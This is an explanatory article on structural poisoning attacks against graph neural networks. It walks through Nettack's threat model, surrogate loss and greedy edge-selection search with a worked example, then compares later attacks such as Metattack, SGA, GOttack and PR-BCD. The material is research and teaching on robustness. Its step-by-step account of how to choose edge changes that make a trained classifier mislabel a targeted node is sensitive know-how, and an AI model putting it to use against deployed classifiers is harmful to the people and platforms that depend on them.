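# Structural Poisoning Attacks on Graph Neural Networks and the Degree-Distribution Constraint

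## What is a structural poisoning attack on a graph neural network?

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as papers linked by citations or people linked by friendships. It classifies each item partly from the item's own properties and partly from the items it links to. In a structural poisoning attack, someone adds or removes a few of those links before the model trains. The trained model then misclassifies a chosen item, even though the attacker has not changed the model's code or the item's own properties.

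*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, the first such attack on neural networks for graphs whose nodes carry features. Nettack changes edges only in ways that leave the degree distribution (how many nodes have one link, two links and so on) almost unchanged. The researchers studied these attacks because such models are likely to be used where people already have a reason to interfere. For example, spammers plant false information in social networks and fraudsters manipulate online reviews.

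### A citation network as a graph

Cora-ML, one of the three datasets in the 2018 study, consists of 2,810 scientific papers and 7,981 citation links. Each paper is a node and each link an edge, and the edge runs both ways regardless of which paper cites which. Two tables hold everything the model sees. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every paper, with a 1 where two papers share a link and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix $X$ has a row for every paper and a column for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 where the word occurs in the abstract. A node's degree is its number of edges; in Cora-ML the average is about 5.7. (Some dataset tables, including the one in *Uncertainty for Active Learning on Graphs* (2024), list 15,962 edges for the same graph because they count every link from both ends.)

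Every paper belongs to one of seven classes, including neural networks, theory and probabilistic models. Node classification means predicting the class of every node from the labels of a few. Zügner and colleagues trained on 10% of the labels, used another 10% to decide when to stop training, and hid the remaining 80%.

Links help because of homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class. In Cora-ML, 78% of edges join two papers of the same class. The gain can be large. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports scores of 55.9% for a two-layer network that ignored the edges and 79.8% for one that used them. Because the model's prediction for a paper depends on the paper's neighbours, an attacker who changes those neighbours can influence the prediction.

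### How a prediction comes to depend on nodes two steps away

The model that Nettack's authors mainly studied is the graph convolutional network, or GCN, of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. With two layers it computes

$$H=\sigma\left(\hat A X W^{(1)}\right),\qquad Z=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat A H W^{(2)}\right),$$

where $\hat A=\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}$ and $\tilde A=A+I$.

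$H$ is the output of the first layer. The learned matrix $W^{(1)}$ turns each paper's words into a short list of numbers. Multiplying by $\hat A$ replaces each paper's list with a weighted sum of its own list and its neighbours' lists. $\sigma$ is usually ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The second layer repeats the mixing on $H$, with $W^{(2)}$ producing one score per class. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, so $Z_{vc}$ is the probability that node $v$ belongs to class $c$.

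The identity matrix $I$ gives every node a self-loop (a link to itself), so that a paper's own words stay in the sum. $\tilde D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees, counting the self-loop. The weight between two linked papers $u$ and $v$ is therefore $1/\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}$, where $d$ is the degree without the self-loop.

Adding one edge changes the weights more for a paper with few links than for one with many. For a paper with three links, the weight on its own word list is 1/4 and the weight on a neighbour with eight links is 1/6. If the paper gains a fourth link, to a paper that previously had only one, the weight on its own list falls to 1/5, the old neighbour's weight falls to about 0.15, and the new neighbour's weight is $1/\sqrt{15}$, or about 0.26. In that layer, the new neighbour has more weight than the paper's own words. For a paper with 100 links, the same addition lowers the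 existing weights by 1% or less.

After one layer, a node's representation reflects its neighbours. After two, it also reflects their neighbours, which the first layer had already mixed into the neighbours' representations. In a two-layer network, nodes more than two steps away contribute no features to the prediction. Their links can still affect it slightly, because an extra edge on a node two steps away raises that node's degree and so lowers its weight.

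Training opens another route. The model picks $\theta=\{W^{(1)},W^{(2)}\}$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss on the labelled nodes $\mathcal V_L$,

$$L(\theta;A,X)=\sum_{u\in\mathcal V_L}\ln\frac{1}{Z_{uc_u}},$$

where $c_u$ is the known class of node $u$. Every node shares the same weights, so edges that distort what the model learns from the labelled papers can also shift predictions far away from them.

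### Why the change comes before training

In the standard setup, called transductive, all 2,810 papers are present during training with their abstracts and links, and only labels are missing. The user trains the model on the whole graph and then predicts the missing labels on that same graph, so the model is never tested on a paper that was absent during training.

A poisoning attack alters the graph before the model trains on it. An evasion attack alters only the input to a trained model, whose parameters stay fixed. Zügner and colleagues treat poisoning as the natural case. They argue that if the papers to classify are already part of the training data, anyone who tampers with them has also tampered with the training data, so a fair test requires retraining the model.

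Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, give a stronger reason to distrust evasion tests in this setting. A defender who has already seen the clean graph can store a copy and use it in place of the attacked graph when making predictions. Accuracy under any attack then equals clean accuracy, even though the model has not learned to resist attacks. In their experiments, a flexible network came close to this by memorising, keeping almost constant accuracy under severe attack. They propose using the inductive setting instead, where new nodes arrive after training. Evasion makes sense there, for example when a shop uses last month's model to score this week's accounts.

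*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) favors studying evasion over poisoning, on the grounds that a model can fit a badly corrupted graph and the defender has no way to notice. In its supporting experiment, a GCN trained on a citation network with entirely random labels still reached nearly 100% training accuracy. But the experiment randomized only the labels and left the edges unchanged. It shows that high training accuracy is no evidence of clean data, which seems a better reason to limit what a poisoner may change than to stop studying poisoning.

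Zügner and colleagues also expected poisoning to be harder than evasion, since the model can adapt to the altered graph. Recent results for small attacks don't support this. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) let Nettack make a single change per target. A GCN on the Cora citation network misclassified 29.6% of the targets when its parameters stayed fixed and 33.5% after retraining. On CiteSeer, another citation network, the figures were 28.1% and 36.4%. Retraining did not reduce the errors, though the increases are about the size of the standard deviations, and retraining alone probably flips some borderline nodes.

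### What the attacker may change and know

Security researchers describe an attack by its threat model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST, sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Nettack happens during training and is meant to cause one wrong prediction.

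The target node, $v_0$, is the node whose prediction the attacker wants to change. The attacker controls a set of attacker nodes, $\mathcal A$, and every altered edge must touch at least one of them. In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node, so every altered edge touches the target. In an influencer attack, the target lies outside $\mathcal A$. For example, a fraudster might hijack some accounts to change how the model classifies an account he does not control. Read literally, the formal rule would let an attacker node link itself to the target, but "Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data" excludes this by describing influencer attacks as ones in which nobody manipulates the target directly. Its influencer tests used five randomly chosen neighbours of the target as attacker nodes.

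The budget $\Delta$ caps the number of changes. For a purely structural attack,

$$\sum_{u<v}\left|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}\right|\le\Delta,$$

where $A'$ is the altered matrix and each pair of nodes counts once. Nettack can also flip entries of $X$, which draw on the same budget. In the main experiments $\Delta$ was the target's degree plus two, because well-connected nodes are harder to move. That is a generous allowance for a direct attack: it is enough to remove every original edge of the target and add two new ones, if no other rule forbids it.

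The classification margin, which measures the attack's success, is the model's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class. A paper with probability 0.7 for its true class and 0.2 for the runner-up has a margin of 0.5. A negative margin means that the model has misclassified the paper.

The default attacker sees the whole graph, all the features and the known labels, but not the model that will eventually train on them. Ngo and colleagues call this the gray-box setting. They reserve "white-box" for an attacker who also knows the model's parameters, and "black-box" for one who has neither parameters nor labels. Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) point out in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* that full knowledge of the data is realistic for citation networks, because links, abstracts and topics are public, while a company may well keep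 its classifier secret.

Zügner and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker who could see only the part of the graph around the target. A direct attack still did significant damage when that part covered 10% of the graph. An influencer attack needed about 75% of the graph and more changes.

### Choosing edges for a model that does not exist yet

The attacker wants the best set of edges, but how good a set is depends on a model that will train on those very edges. Written out for a structural attack, the problem is

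$$\max_{A'}\;\max_{c\ne c_{\text{old}}}\;\ln Z^*_{v_0c}-\ln Z^*_{v_0c_{\text{old}}}\qquad\text{where}\quad Z^*=f_{\theta^*}(A',X),\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta L(\theta;A',X).$$

Here $c_{\text{old}}$ is the target's original class, $f_\theta$ is the GCN, and $A'$ ranges over the graphs that the budget and other rules allow. The outer level picks edges that push some wrong class as far above the original class as possible. The inner level is ordinary training on the altered graph. For an evasion attack, the inner level would use the original $A$, so $\theta^*$ would be constant and the problem would have only one level.

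The two levels would be hard to handle even with continuous data such as images, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. But an edge is either present or absent, so the attacker must search over combinations of changes. A direct attacker who makes exactly five edge changes to one Cora-ML paper has about $1.5\times10^{15}$ sets to choose from. If the attacker can change edges between any pair of papers, there are around $8\times10^{30}$. Scoring each set requires its own training run, so at one second per run, a complete search for the direct attack would take about 46 million years. Even one run per set is not enough to determine its score, because training starts from random weights. Zügner and colleagues averaged their poisoning results over ten runs.

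*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, the 2019 summary of the Nettack paper of the same title, calls the exact problem intractable. Nettack avoids solving the inner training problem by training a simpler surrogate model once on the clean graph and choosing which edges to change based on their effect on that model. Retraining happens only in the evaluation, which is therefore a fair test of poisoning, although the search doesn't take retraining into account.

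### Earlier and parallel attacks

Researchers had been attacking classifiers, including support vector machines and image networks, for years before 2018. Nearly all of that work assumed independent data points, so someone who wanted a trained model to misclassify one image had to alter that image. Nodes in a graph are not independent, so an attacker can change the prediction for one node by altering other nodes, which is called an influencer attack.

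Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, attacked graph models at about the same time and describe the Munich work as parallel to their own. They attacked only classifiers that had already been trained, so theirs are evasion attacks. Their main method uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to edit edges, with only the classifier's predicted labels as feedback. For node classification, they allowed the agent to delete one edge within two steps of the target, which cut a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 81.0% to 71.2%. Trying every permitted deletion would have cut it to 70.7%, so the agent did nearly as much damage as was possible under that limit.

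They were cautious about the budget because a change in any attack of this type should fool the classifier without changing the right answer. Their definition therefore requires the original and modified graphs to be equivalent in meaning. They could check this where the right answer is computable. One of their tasks was to count the connected components in 15,000 random graphs, and their attacks cut accuracy from above 90% to roughly 40–60% in many settings while the true count stayed the same. Nobody can compute a paper's true topic from its links in a citation network, so there they relied on keeping the changes small. Deleting two edges would have lowered accuracy to 60% or less, but they judged that too large a change for nodes with so few edges.

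Nettack and the node attacks of Dai and colleagues each target one node at a time. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) introduced a poisoning attack on the model's overall accuracy that tackles the two-level problem directly. It treats the graph as a hyperparameter and computes how changing each edge would affect the loss after training. The attacker cannot see the test labels, so it raises the loss on the labelled nodes, or on the unlabelled nodes using its own guesses for their labels. The poisoned GCNs could be less accurate than a simple baseline that ignores the edges.

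Nettack targets a single prediction and limits the number of changes to the target node's degree plus two, which is seven or eight for a typical paper in Cora-ML. The budget for an attack on overall accuracy is usually a percentage of all edges, and Gosch and colleagues calculate that 5% on Cora-ML permits 798 changes. Without a further limit per node, that is enough to rewire many neighbourhoods completely.

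## How does Nettack choose which edges to add or remove?

Nettack alters the graph one change at a time. It calculates how far each allowed change would push the surrogate model towards a wrong answer for the target. It then makes the most damaging change and repeats the process on the new graph until it has used up the budget.

### A GCN without its non-linearity

A two-layer GCN averages word lists over neighbours, applies ReLU, and averages again. Nettack's surrogate model leaves out the ReLU. With nothing between the two rounds of averaging, they merge into one, and so do the two learned matrices:

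$$Z'=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat A\hat A X W^{(1)}W^{(2)}\right)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat A^2XW\right).$$

The entry $[\hat A^2]_{vu}$ is the weight of node $u$'s words in the prediction for node $v$, summed over every two-step route between them (a self-loop counts as a step). $W$ has a row for each word and a column for each class, which for Cora-ML makes 2,879 × 7 = 20,153 numbers. Since $\hat A^2X$ doesn't depend on $W$, the attacker can calculate it once and then train the surrogate by ordinary logistic regression on the averaged word lists. As Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, the surrogate is identical to the two-layer version of the model later known as Simplified Graph Convolution (SGC).

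Nettack's calculations are exact for the surrogate but only approximate for the GCN that will eventually train on the altered graph. The GCN uses ReLU, which keeps a number or sets it to zero depending on the sum over all neighbours, so the effect of one neighbour's words depends on what the other neighbours contain. The surrogate has no ReLU, so each node's words add their share regardless of the other nodes' words.

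The attacker trains $W$ once, on the clean graph and the known labels, and never updates it. The surrogate loss for the target $v_0$ is

$$\mathcal L_s(A,X;W,v_0)=\max_{c\ne c_{\text{old}}}\left[\hat A^2XW\right]_{v_0c}-\left[\hat A^2XW\right]_{v_0c_{\text{old}}},$$

the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the original class. It is positive when the surrogate misclassifies the target. The softmax has disappeared because the attacker wants a difference of log-probabilities. The softmax subtracts the same normalising term from the log-probability of every class, and the term cancels.

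For a fixed wrong class $c$, the loss splits into one term per node:

$$\sum_u\left[\hat A^2\right]_{v_0u}r_u,\qquad r_u=[XW]_{uc}-[XW]_{uc_{\text{old}}}.$$

Here $r_u$ measures how strongly node $u$'s words favour the wrong class over the original one. Editing edges doesn't change any $r_u$, because it doesn't affect $X$ or $W$. It only changes the weights in the target's row of $\hat A^2$. A structural attack on the surrogate is therefore a search for the edge changes that put as much weight as possible on nodes with positive $r_u$ and as little as possible on nodes with negative $r_u$.

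### One change at a time

Even with $W$ fixed, finding the best set of changes is intractable, since the number of sets is as large as before. Zügner and colleagues use a greedy search instead:

1. List every pair of nodes that the attacker may flip, meaning add the edge if it is missing and delete it if it is there. The pair must include an attacker node, and the flip must pass the degree test.
2. For each pair on the list, calculate the surrogate loss that the graph would have after the flip.
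3. Make the flip with the highest loss.
4. Go back to the first step with the new graph, until the number of changes reaches $\Delta$.

The attacker then hands the altered graph over, and the real model trains on it from scratch.

A direct attack on one Cora-ML paper has at most 2,809 node pairs to evaluate per round, so five rounds take about 14,000 evaluations. Each takes a little arithmetic, whereas the complete search needs a training run for each evaluation.

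The loop continues after the surrogate first misclassifies the target. This helps because the GCN trained later will differ from the surrogate, and a bigger margin on the surrogate makes the misclassification more likely to carry over. With more than two classes, the highest-scoring wrong class can change as edges flip, so Nettack takes the maximum over wrong classes again for each flip.

### A five-node example

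In a graph of five papers, the target $t$ is linked to $a$ and $b$, which are also linked to each other. The other two papers, $w$ and $x$, are linked only to each other. Suppose training produces a $W$ that gives $r=-1$ for $t$, $a$ and $b$, and $r=+1$ for $w$ and $x$. The attack is direct, so it can flip only the edges $t$–$a$ and $t$–$b$ and the non-edges $t$–$w$ and $t$–$x$. To keep the arithmetic short, the example has only two classes and leaves out the degree test and feature changes.

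Here $\tilde d$ is a node's degree including its self-loop. In the clean graph, nodes $t$, $a$ and $b$ each have $\tilde d=3$, so every entry of $\hat A$ among them is 1/3, and so is every entry of $\hat A^2$. The loss is $-\tfrac13-\tfrac13-\tfrac13=-1.000$.

Now add $t$–$w$. The degrees become 4 for $t$, 3 for $a$, $b$ and $w$, and 2 for $x$. In $\hat A$, the weight of $t$ on itself is 1/4, and its weight on each of $a$, $b$ and $w$ is $1/\sqrt{4\cdot3}=0.2887$. Summing over the two-step routes gives the new row of $\hat A^2$:

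$$
\begin{aligned}
[\hat A^2]_{tt}&=\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14+3\cdot\tfrac1{12}=0.3125\\
[\hat A^2]_{ta}=[\hat A^2]_{tb}&=0.2887\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac13+\tfrac13\right)=0.2646\\
[\hat A^2]_{tw}&=0.2887\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac13\right)=0.1684\\
[\hat A^2]_{tx}&=0.2887\cdot\tfrac1{\sqrt6}=0.1179
\end{aligned}
$$

The loss is $-0.3125-0.2646-0.2646+0.1684+0.1179=-0.555$. Adding $t$–$x$ gives the same number, because $w$ and $x$ are interchangeable at this point.

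The alternative is to delete $t$–$a$. The degrees are then 2 for $t$ and $a$ and 3 for $b$, and the row becomes

$$[\hat A^2]_{tt}=\tfrac14+\tfrac16=0.4167,\qquad[\hat A^2]_{tb}=\tfrac1{\sqrt6}\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac13\right)=0.3402,\qquad[\hat A^2]_{ta}=\tfrac16=0.1667.$$

The loss is −0.924. Paper $a$ still has weight 1/6 after the deletion because its words reach $t$ through $b$. Deleting $t$–$b$ also gives −0.924, so the insertion is much better than either deletion.

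The table shows the loss each flip would produce in each round, with the chosen flip in bold. When two flips tie, the choice is arbitrary.

| Round | Loss before | Flip $t$–$a$ | Flip $t$–$b$ | Flip $t$–$w$ | Flip $t$–$x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.000 | −0.924 | −0.924 | **−0.555** | −0.555 |
| 2 | −0.555 | −0.333 | −0.333 | −1.000 | **−0.307** |
| 3 | −0.307 | **−0.070** | −0.070 | −0.555 | −0.555 |
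| 4 | −0.070 | −0.307 | **+0.333** | −0.333 | −0.333 |

After the fourth change the loss is positive, and the surrogate assigns $t$ to the wrong class.

The choice in round 2 is close. If the attacker had deleted $t$–$a$ in that round (−0.333) and then $t$–$b$, the target's only neighbour would be $w$ and the loss would be +0.090. An exhaustive search would therefore flip this target with a budget of three changes. Nettack's greedy search needs four because it picks the best next step without looking further ahead.

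The usual budget of degree plus two allows four changes here, which is enough to replace both of $t$'s neighbours, $a$ and $b$, with $w$ and $x$. Only $t$'s own words remain from its old evidence, with a weight of 1/3. The graph is still a triangle and a separate pair, though different papers now form each part. Three papers have two links and two have one, as at the start.

An influencer attack on the same target gains less from each change. If the attacker controls $a$ and $b$ but may not change $t$'s own links, the best first move is to link one of them to $w$ or $x$. Adding $a$–$w$ raises the loss to −0.792, an increase less than half as large as that from the direct insertion. The words of $w$ now reach $t$ only through $a$, where they share the weight with the words of $a$, $b$ and $t$. Node $x$ is three steps from $t$ and contributes nothing.

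### Why the attack links the target to other classes

The example's first two changes are insertions between classes because a deletion cannot bring new nodes within two steps of the target. It can only shift weight among the nodes already there. Every entry of $\hat A^2$ is zero or positive, so if all of those nodes have negative $r_u$, the loss stays negative however many edges the attacker deletes. In the example, deleting both of the target's edges leaves $t$ with only its own words and returns the loss to −1.000.

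Homophily makes this the usual situation, since the words of same-class neighbours tend to favour that class too. Adding an edge to a node in another class helps the attacker by bringing in nodes with positive $r_u$ and by raising the target's degree, which reduces the weight on its old neighbours. In the first round, the combined weight on $t$, $a$ and $b$ fell from 1.000 to 0.842. The new neighbour's own neighbours also contribute. Of the 0.286 that the insertion added to the loss through the other class, 0.118 came from $x$, which was not linked to the target in that round.

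Deletions become worthwhile once the target has neighbours from the wrong class, because removing an old neighbour then gives more weight to the new ones. Deleting $t$–$a$ would have gained 0.076 in round 1, but it gained 0.237 in round 3.

Which node of the other class makes the best partner? The weight that reaches the target by routes through a new neighbour $w$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_t}}\times\text{the average of }\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u}}\text{ over }w\text{ and all its neighbours},$$

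where the degrees are those after the insertion. (This follows from writing out $\hat A_{tw}\sum_u\hat A_{wu}$.) So if several candidates have equally strong words, the best one is in a thinly connected part of the graph, where both the candidate and its neighbours have few links. A well-known paper with hundreds of citations would be a poor choice if its neighbours are also well connected.

Linking nodes of different classes explains only part of the damage, though. On Cora-ML, about 81% of the changes made by Metattack, the attack on overall accuracy that Zügner and Günnemann published in 2019, were insertions, and 71.4% of all changes were insertions between classes. They compared it with a baseline called DICE, which deletes random edges within classes and inserts random edges between them, and which could use the true labels of every node. With 5% of edges changed, DICE raised a GCN's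 error rate on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 18.0%, while Metattack raised it to 24.5%. Zügner and Günnemann checked the inserted edges for other patterns, including the two nodes' degrees and the distance between them before the insertion. They found only a slight tendency towards distant, low-degree nodes, and concluded that what made those edges so damaging was still an open question.

### Updating a score without recomputing it

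In each round Nettack needs the target's row of $\hat A^2$ for thousands of slightly different graphs. Multiplying out the matrix every time would be slow. Theorem 5.1 of the Nettack paper gives a shortcut, which rests on writing an entry of $\hat A^2$ as

$$[\hat A^2]_{uv}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u\tilde d_v}}\sum_k\frac{\tilde a_{uk}\tilde a_{kv}}{\tilde d_k},$$

where $\tilde a_{uk}$ is 1 if $u$ and $k$ share an edge or are the same node, and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over every node $k$ that can serve as a stepping stone between $u$ and $v$.

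Flipping the pair $(m,n)$ changes the degrees of $m$ and $n$ and no others, and it changes only the matrix entries between these two. So the terms for $k=m$ and $k=n$ are the only ones in the sum that can change. Write $g_{uv}$ for the sum, which equals the old weight times $\sqrt{\tilde d_u\tilde d_v}$. Taking out the two old terms and putting in the new ones gives

$$g'_{uv}=g_{uv}-\sum_{k\in\{m,n\}}\left(\frac{\tilde a_{uk}\tilde a_{kv}}{\tilde d_k}-\frac{\tilde a'_{uk}\tilde a'_{kv}}{\tilde d'_k}\right),$$

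with primes for values after the flip. Dividing $g'_{uv}$ by the square root of $\tilde d'_u\tilde d'_v$ gives the new weight. (The paper writes out the terms separately, but the content is the same.) The formula contains a handful of additions and divisions, whatever the size of the graph.

We can check this on the example by computing the weight of $a$ in the prediction for $t$ after adding the edge $t$–$w$. The old weight times $\sqrt{3\cdot3}$ is 1. The new edge raises the degree of $t$ from 3 to 4, so its contribution as an intermediate node falls from 1/3 to 1/4. The node $w$ contributes nothing because it has no link to $a$. The new weight is therefore $\left(1-\tfrac13+\tfrac14\right)/\sqrt{4\cdot3}=\tfrac{11}{12}/\sqrt{12}\approx0.2646$, which matches the value found earlier.

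The attack's running time grows in proportion to

$$\Delta\cdot|\mathcal A|\cdot\left(N\cdot th_{v_0}+D\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of nodes, $D$ the number of features and $th_{v_0}$ the number of nodes within two steps of the target. There are $\Delta$ rounds. In each round every attacker node has up to $N$ possible partners, and for each partner Nettack updates one entry per node in the target's two-step neighbourhood. The $D$ covers feature changes, each of which takes constant time. If everything around a Cora-ML paper had the average degree of 5.7, the neighbourhood would hold about 33 nodes, so one round of a direct attack would need somewhere near 93,000 updates, which is very little work for a computer. An influencer attack with five attacker nodes needs about five times as many. The degree test adds no term to the formula, because Nettack can update that statistic in constant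 time as well.

The factor $N$ adds little to Nettack's running time on a graph with 2,810 papers, but it slows the attack noticeably on one with hundreds of thousands. In the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, which gave every method up to 120 hours, Nettack did not finish on a citation graph of 169,343 papers.

### Exact scores and gradients

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a tiny change in each pixel. The equivalent for a graph is to treat an entry of $A$ as a number between 0 and 1 and use the slope of the loss at its current value to estimate the loss at the opposite value. In their conference slides, Zügner and colleagues draw this estimate as a straight line that starts at the loss without the edge but does not pass through the actual loss with the edge.

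The example shows how large the error in the gradient estimate can be. Let $s$ be the entry for $t$–$w$, with $s=0$ for no edge and $s=1$ for an edge. The slope of the surrogate loss at $s=0$ is 0.878, so the estimated loss after the insertion is −0.122. The true loss is −0.555, so the actual gain is about half the estimated gain. For deleting $t$–$a$, the estimated loss is −0.944, quite close to the true −0.924.

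The gradient estimate for the insertion is so inaccurate because adding the link also raises the degrees of $t$ and $w$. The link's weight is $s/\sqrt{(3+s)(2+s)}$, so the denominator grows with $s$, but the slope at $s=0$ uses the denominator from before the link exists. The error doesn't change the ranking here because insertion was ahead by a wide margin. When two candidates are closer, the gradient can pick the worse one.

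Zügner and colleagues plot the true loss against the gradient's prediction for several entries of $A$. In two of the plots, even the gradient's sign is wrong, so following it would help the target. Nettack also beat a gradient-based baseline attack on every dataset. The gap was clearest on PolBlogs, a network of political blogs, where the gradient attack left 41% of GCN targets correctly classified and Nettack left 6%.

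That comparison supports exact scoring, but later evidence is mixed. The 2026 benchmark includes the Fast Gradient Attack (FGA), which picks edges using the gradient of a GCN. On three homophilous citation networks, Nettack had an average rank of 1.65 among seven poisoning attacks, and FGA came second with 3.23. On Chameleon and Squirrel, two Wikipedia-style graphs where linked nodes usually have different classes, FGA came first with an average rank of 1.92 and Nettack second to last with 5.48. The two attacks also use different surrogates, so the benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of exact scoring. Nettack's scores are also exact only for a linear model with frozen weights, so exactness won't help much if that model is a poor approximation of the real one.

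### Changing words as well as edges

Nettack can also add or delete words in an abstract. The surrogate loss is linear in $X$, so the gradient gives the exact effect of a feature change. Flipping word $i$ of node $u$ changes the loss by $[\hat A^2]_{v_0u}\left(W_{ic}-W_{ic_{\text{old}}}\right)$, with a plus sign for an addition and a minus sign for a deletion. In each round Nettack compares the best feature flip with the best edge flip and makes the stronger one. Deleting a word is always allowed, but an added word has to pass a co-occurrence test, since a word that never appears alongside a paper's other words would stand out. The test uses a random walk that starts at one of the paper's original words, chosen at random, and moves to a random word that shares an abstract with it somewhere in the data. The probability of reaching word $i$ is $\frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j\in S_u}E_{ij}/d_j$, where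 $S_u$ is the set of the paper's words, $E_{ij}$ is 1 when words $i$ and $j$ occur together, and $d_j$ is the number of words that occur together with $j$. Nettack accepts the word if this probability exceeds half of the highest value possible, which a word would reach by co-occurring with every word in the paper. Common words have a large $d_j$ and add little to the sum, so having appeared next to "method" or "results" isn't enough. For papers about neural networks, the most frequent change under the test was "probabilistic", a word that already occurred 25 times in that class. Without the test it was "efforts", which occurred twice, followed by "david", which didn't occur at all. On the surrogate, edge changes did more damage than word changes, and a mixture did the most, needing about three changes on average to cause an error.

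### How later attacks select edges

Nettack freezes the weights, scores every possible partner, and makes one change at a time. Later attacks have tried to remove or exploit these simplifications.

Unlike Nettack, Metattack does not keep the model's weights fixed. It uses the same linear model but keeps the softmax. Before each change, it trains this model from a random start for 100 steps, then differentiates through the whole training run to get a gradient for each entry of $A$. It multiplies the gradient by −1 for existing edges, because they can only be deleted, and flips the pair with the highest score. Zügner and colleagues had criticised gradient methods a year earlier because gradients can be a poor guide to the effect of discrete changes, but Metattack accounts for how changing the graph changes the trained weights, which Nettack ignores.

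Metattack also differs from Nettack in that it works by corrupting the trained weights. Zügner and Günnemann used it to alter 25% of Cora-ML's edges, then tested the weights trained on each graph on the other. Weights from the clean graph still classified about 83% of papers correctly on the corrupted graph, down from 85%. Weights from the corrupted graph classified only about half correctly, even on the clean graph. Nettack can't deliberately corrupt the weights because it treats $W$ as a constant, and the few changes it makes for a typical target probably don't shift $W$ much. It changes the contents of the target's neighbourhood instead, which is also why its edges work about as well without retraining.

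On a large graph, Nettack has too many possible partners to score. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (Li, Xie et al., 2020) introduces SGA, which keeps Nettack's surrogate but searches a smaller subgraph. SGA extracts the nodes within two steps of the target and adds outside candidates only from the class that the surrogate considers second most likely for the target. This restriction makes a rule of Nettack's observed preference for linking to other classes. Of the outside candidates, SGA keeps only the $\Delta$ nodes with the largest gradients, since the attacker can't add more than $\Delta$ edges. It then flips edges one at a time by gradient, and whenever it adds an edge, it also adds the new neighbour's neighbours to the subgraph.

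Li and colleagues found that their surrogate's predictions were so confident that the probabilities rounded to 1 and 0 and the gradients vanished, so they divided the scores by a constant before applying the softmax. Nettack's loss avoids this problem because it uses the raw scores. On PubMed, a citation network with 19,717 papers, SGA was up to 1,976 times as fast as Nettack for direct attacks and up to 5,753 times as fast for influencer attacks.

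*GOttack* (Alom, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) narrows the candidates by their position in the graph. It looks at all connected groups of two to five nodes, which can have 30 shapes containing 73 distinct positions, known as orbits. It counts how often each node occupies each orbit and keeps the nodes whose two most frequent orbits are numbers 15 and 18, which are about 23% of all nodes. Both orbits are at the end of a chain, three or four links from the far end, so the selected nodes tend to lie on the outskirts of the graph. GOttack then scores links to these nodes with Nettack's surrogate loss and picks the best.

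The idea came from a pattern in Nettack's own choices. On Cora, 24% of nodes are of this type, but 77% of Nettack's first changes involved one. On PolBlogs the shares were 9% and 97.5%. Alom and colleagues attribute this to distance, since remote nodes are likely to have different labels. The formula for the best partner suggests a second reason, which is that nodes on the outskirts and their neighbours have few links, so the surrogate gives them more weight. The pattern is weak on PubMed (20% and 25%) and absent on BlogCatalog (3.25% and 2.5%), where most links join different classes.

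GOttack maximises the same loss as Nettack over a smaller set of partners, so its first change can't beat Nettack's on the surrogate unless the degree test ruled that change out for Nettack. Yet Alom and colleagues report that a single change made a GCN misclassify 41.5% of targets on Cora with GOttack and 34.1% with Nettack. Any real gain would have to come from differences between the surrogate and the GCN. The later benchmark, which shares four of its five authors with GOttack, found no gain in this setting, with 33.3% for GOttack and 33.5% for Nettack. GOttack's time savings also vary. On BlogCatalog, GOttack took 512 seconds and Nettack took 917, but on PubMed they took 247 and 244.

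PR-BCD (Projected Randomized Block Coordinate Descent), by Geisler and colleagues, assigns each pair of nodes a probability of being flipped and uses the gradient to adjust all these probabilities together, rather than choosing flips one at a time. After each step, it scales the probabilities back so that the expected number of flips stays within $\Delta$. Finally, it draws several random sets of flips from the probabilities and keeps the most damaging set. Because no flip is final before this last step, the method could in principle find the three-change solution that the greedy search missed in the five-node example.

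Storing a probability for every pair of nodes would take far too much memory, as an attack of this kind already needs around 20 GB on PubMed. PR-BCD therefore works on a random block of pairs, keeps those with a positive probability and replaces the rest with new random pairs. Its memory use depends on the block size, and the researchers ran single-target attacks on a graph with 111 million nodes. They designed it as an evasion attack on a model whose parameters the attacker knows. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) adapts it to poisoning.

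Ngo and colleagues compared these methods, apart from Metattack, under one protocol, and no method was best in every setting. On the homophilous networks, when the models were not retrained after the attack, PR-BCD was most often the best attack with a budget of one change, while Nettack was best in 36 of 48 cases with two to five changes. Nettack's greedy search therefore seems to weaken it little in that setting. On the graph of 169,343 papers, SGA was clearly the strongest of the three attacks that finished. The largest failure was Nettack's on Squirrel, where one change caused a GCN to misclassify 2.8% of targets after retraining, compared with 53.5% for SGA and 70.3% for PR-BCD. Nettack's linear surrogate can't fully explain this failure, because SGA uses a surrogate of the same form, and the benchmark results don't establish the cause.

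## Why and how does Nettack keep the degree distribution almost unchanged?

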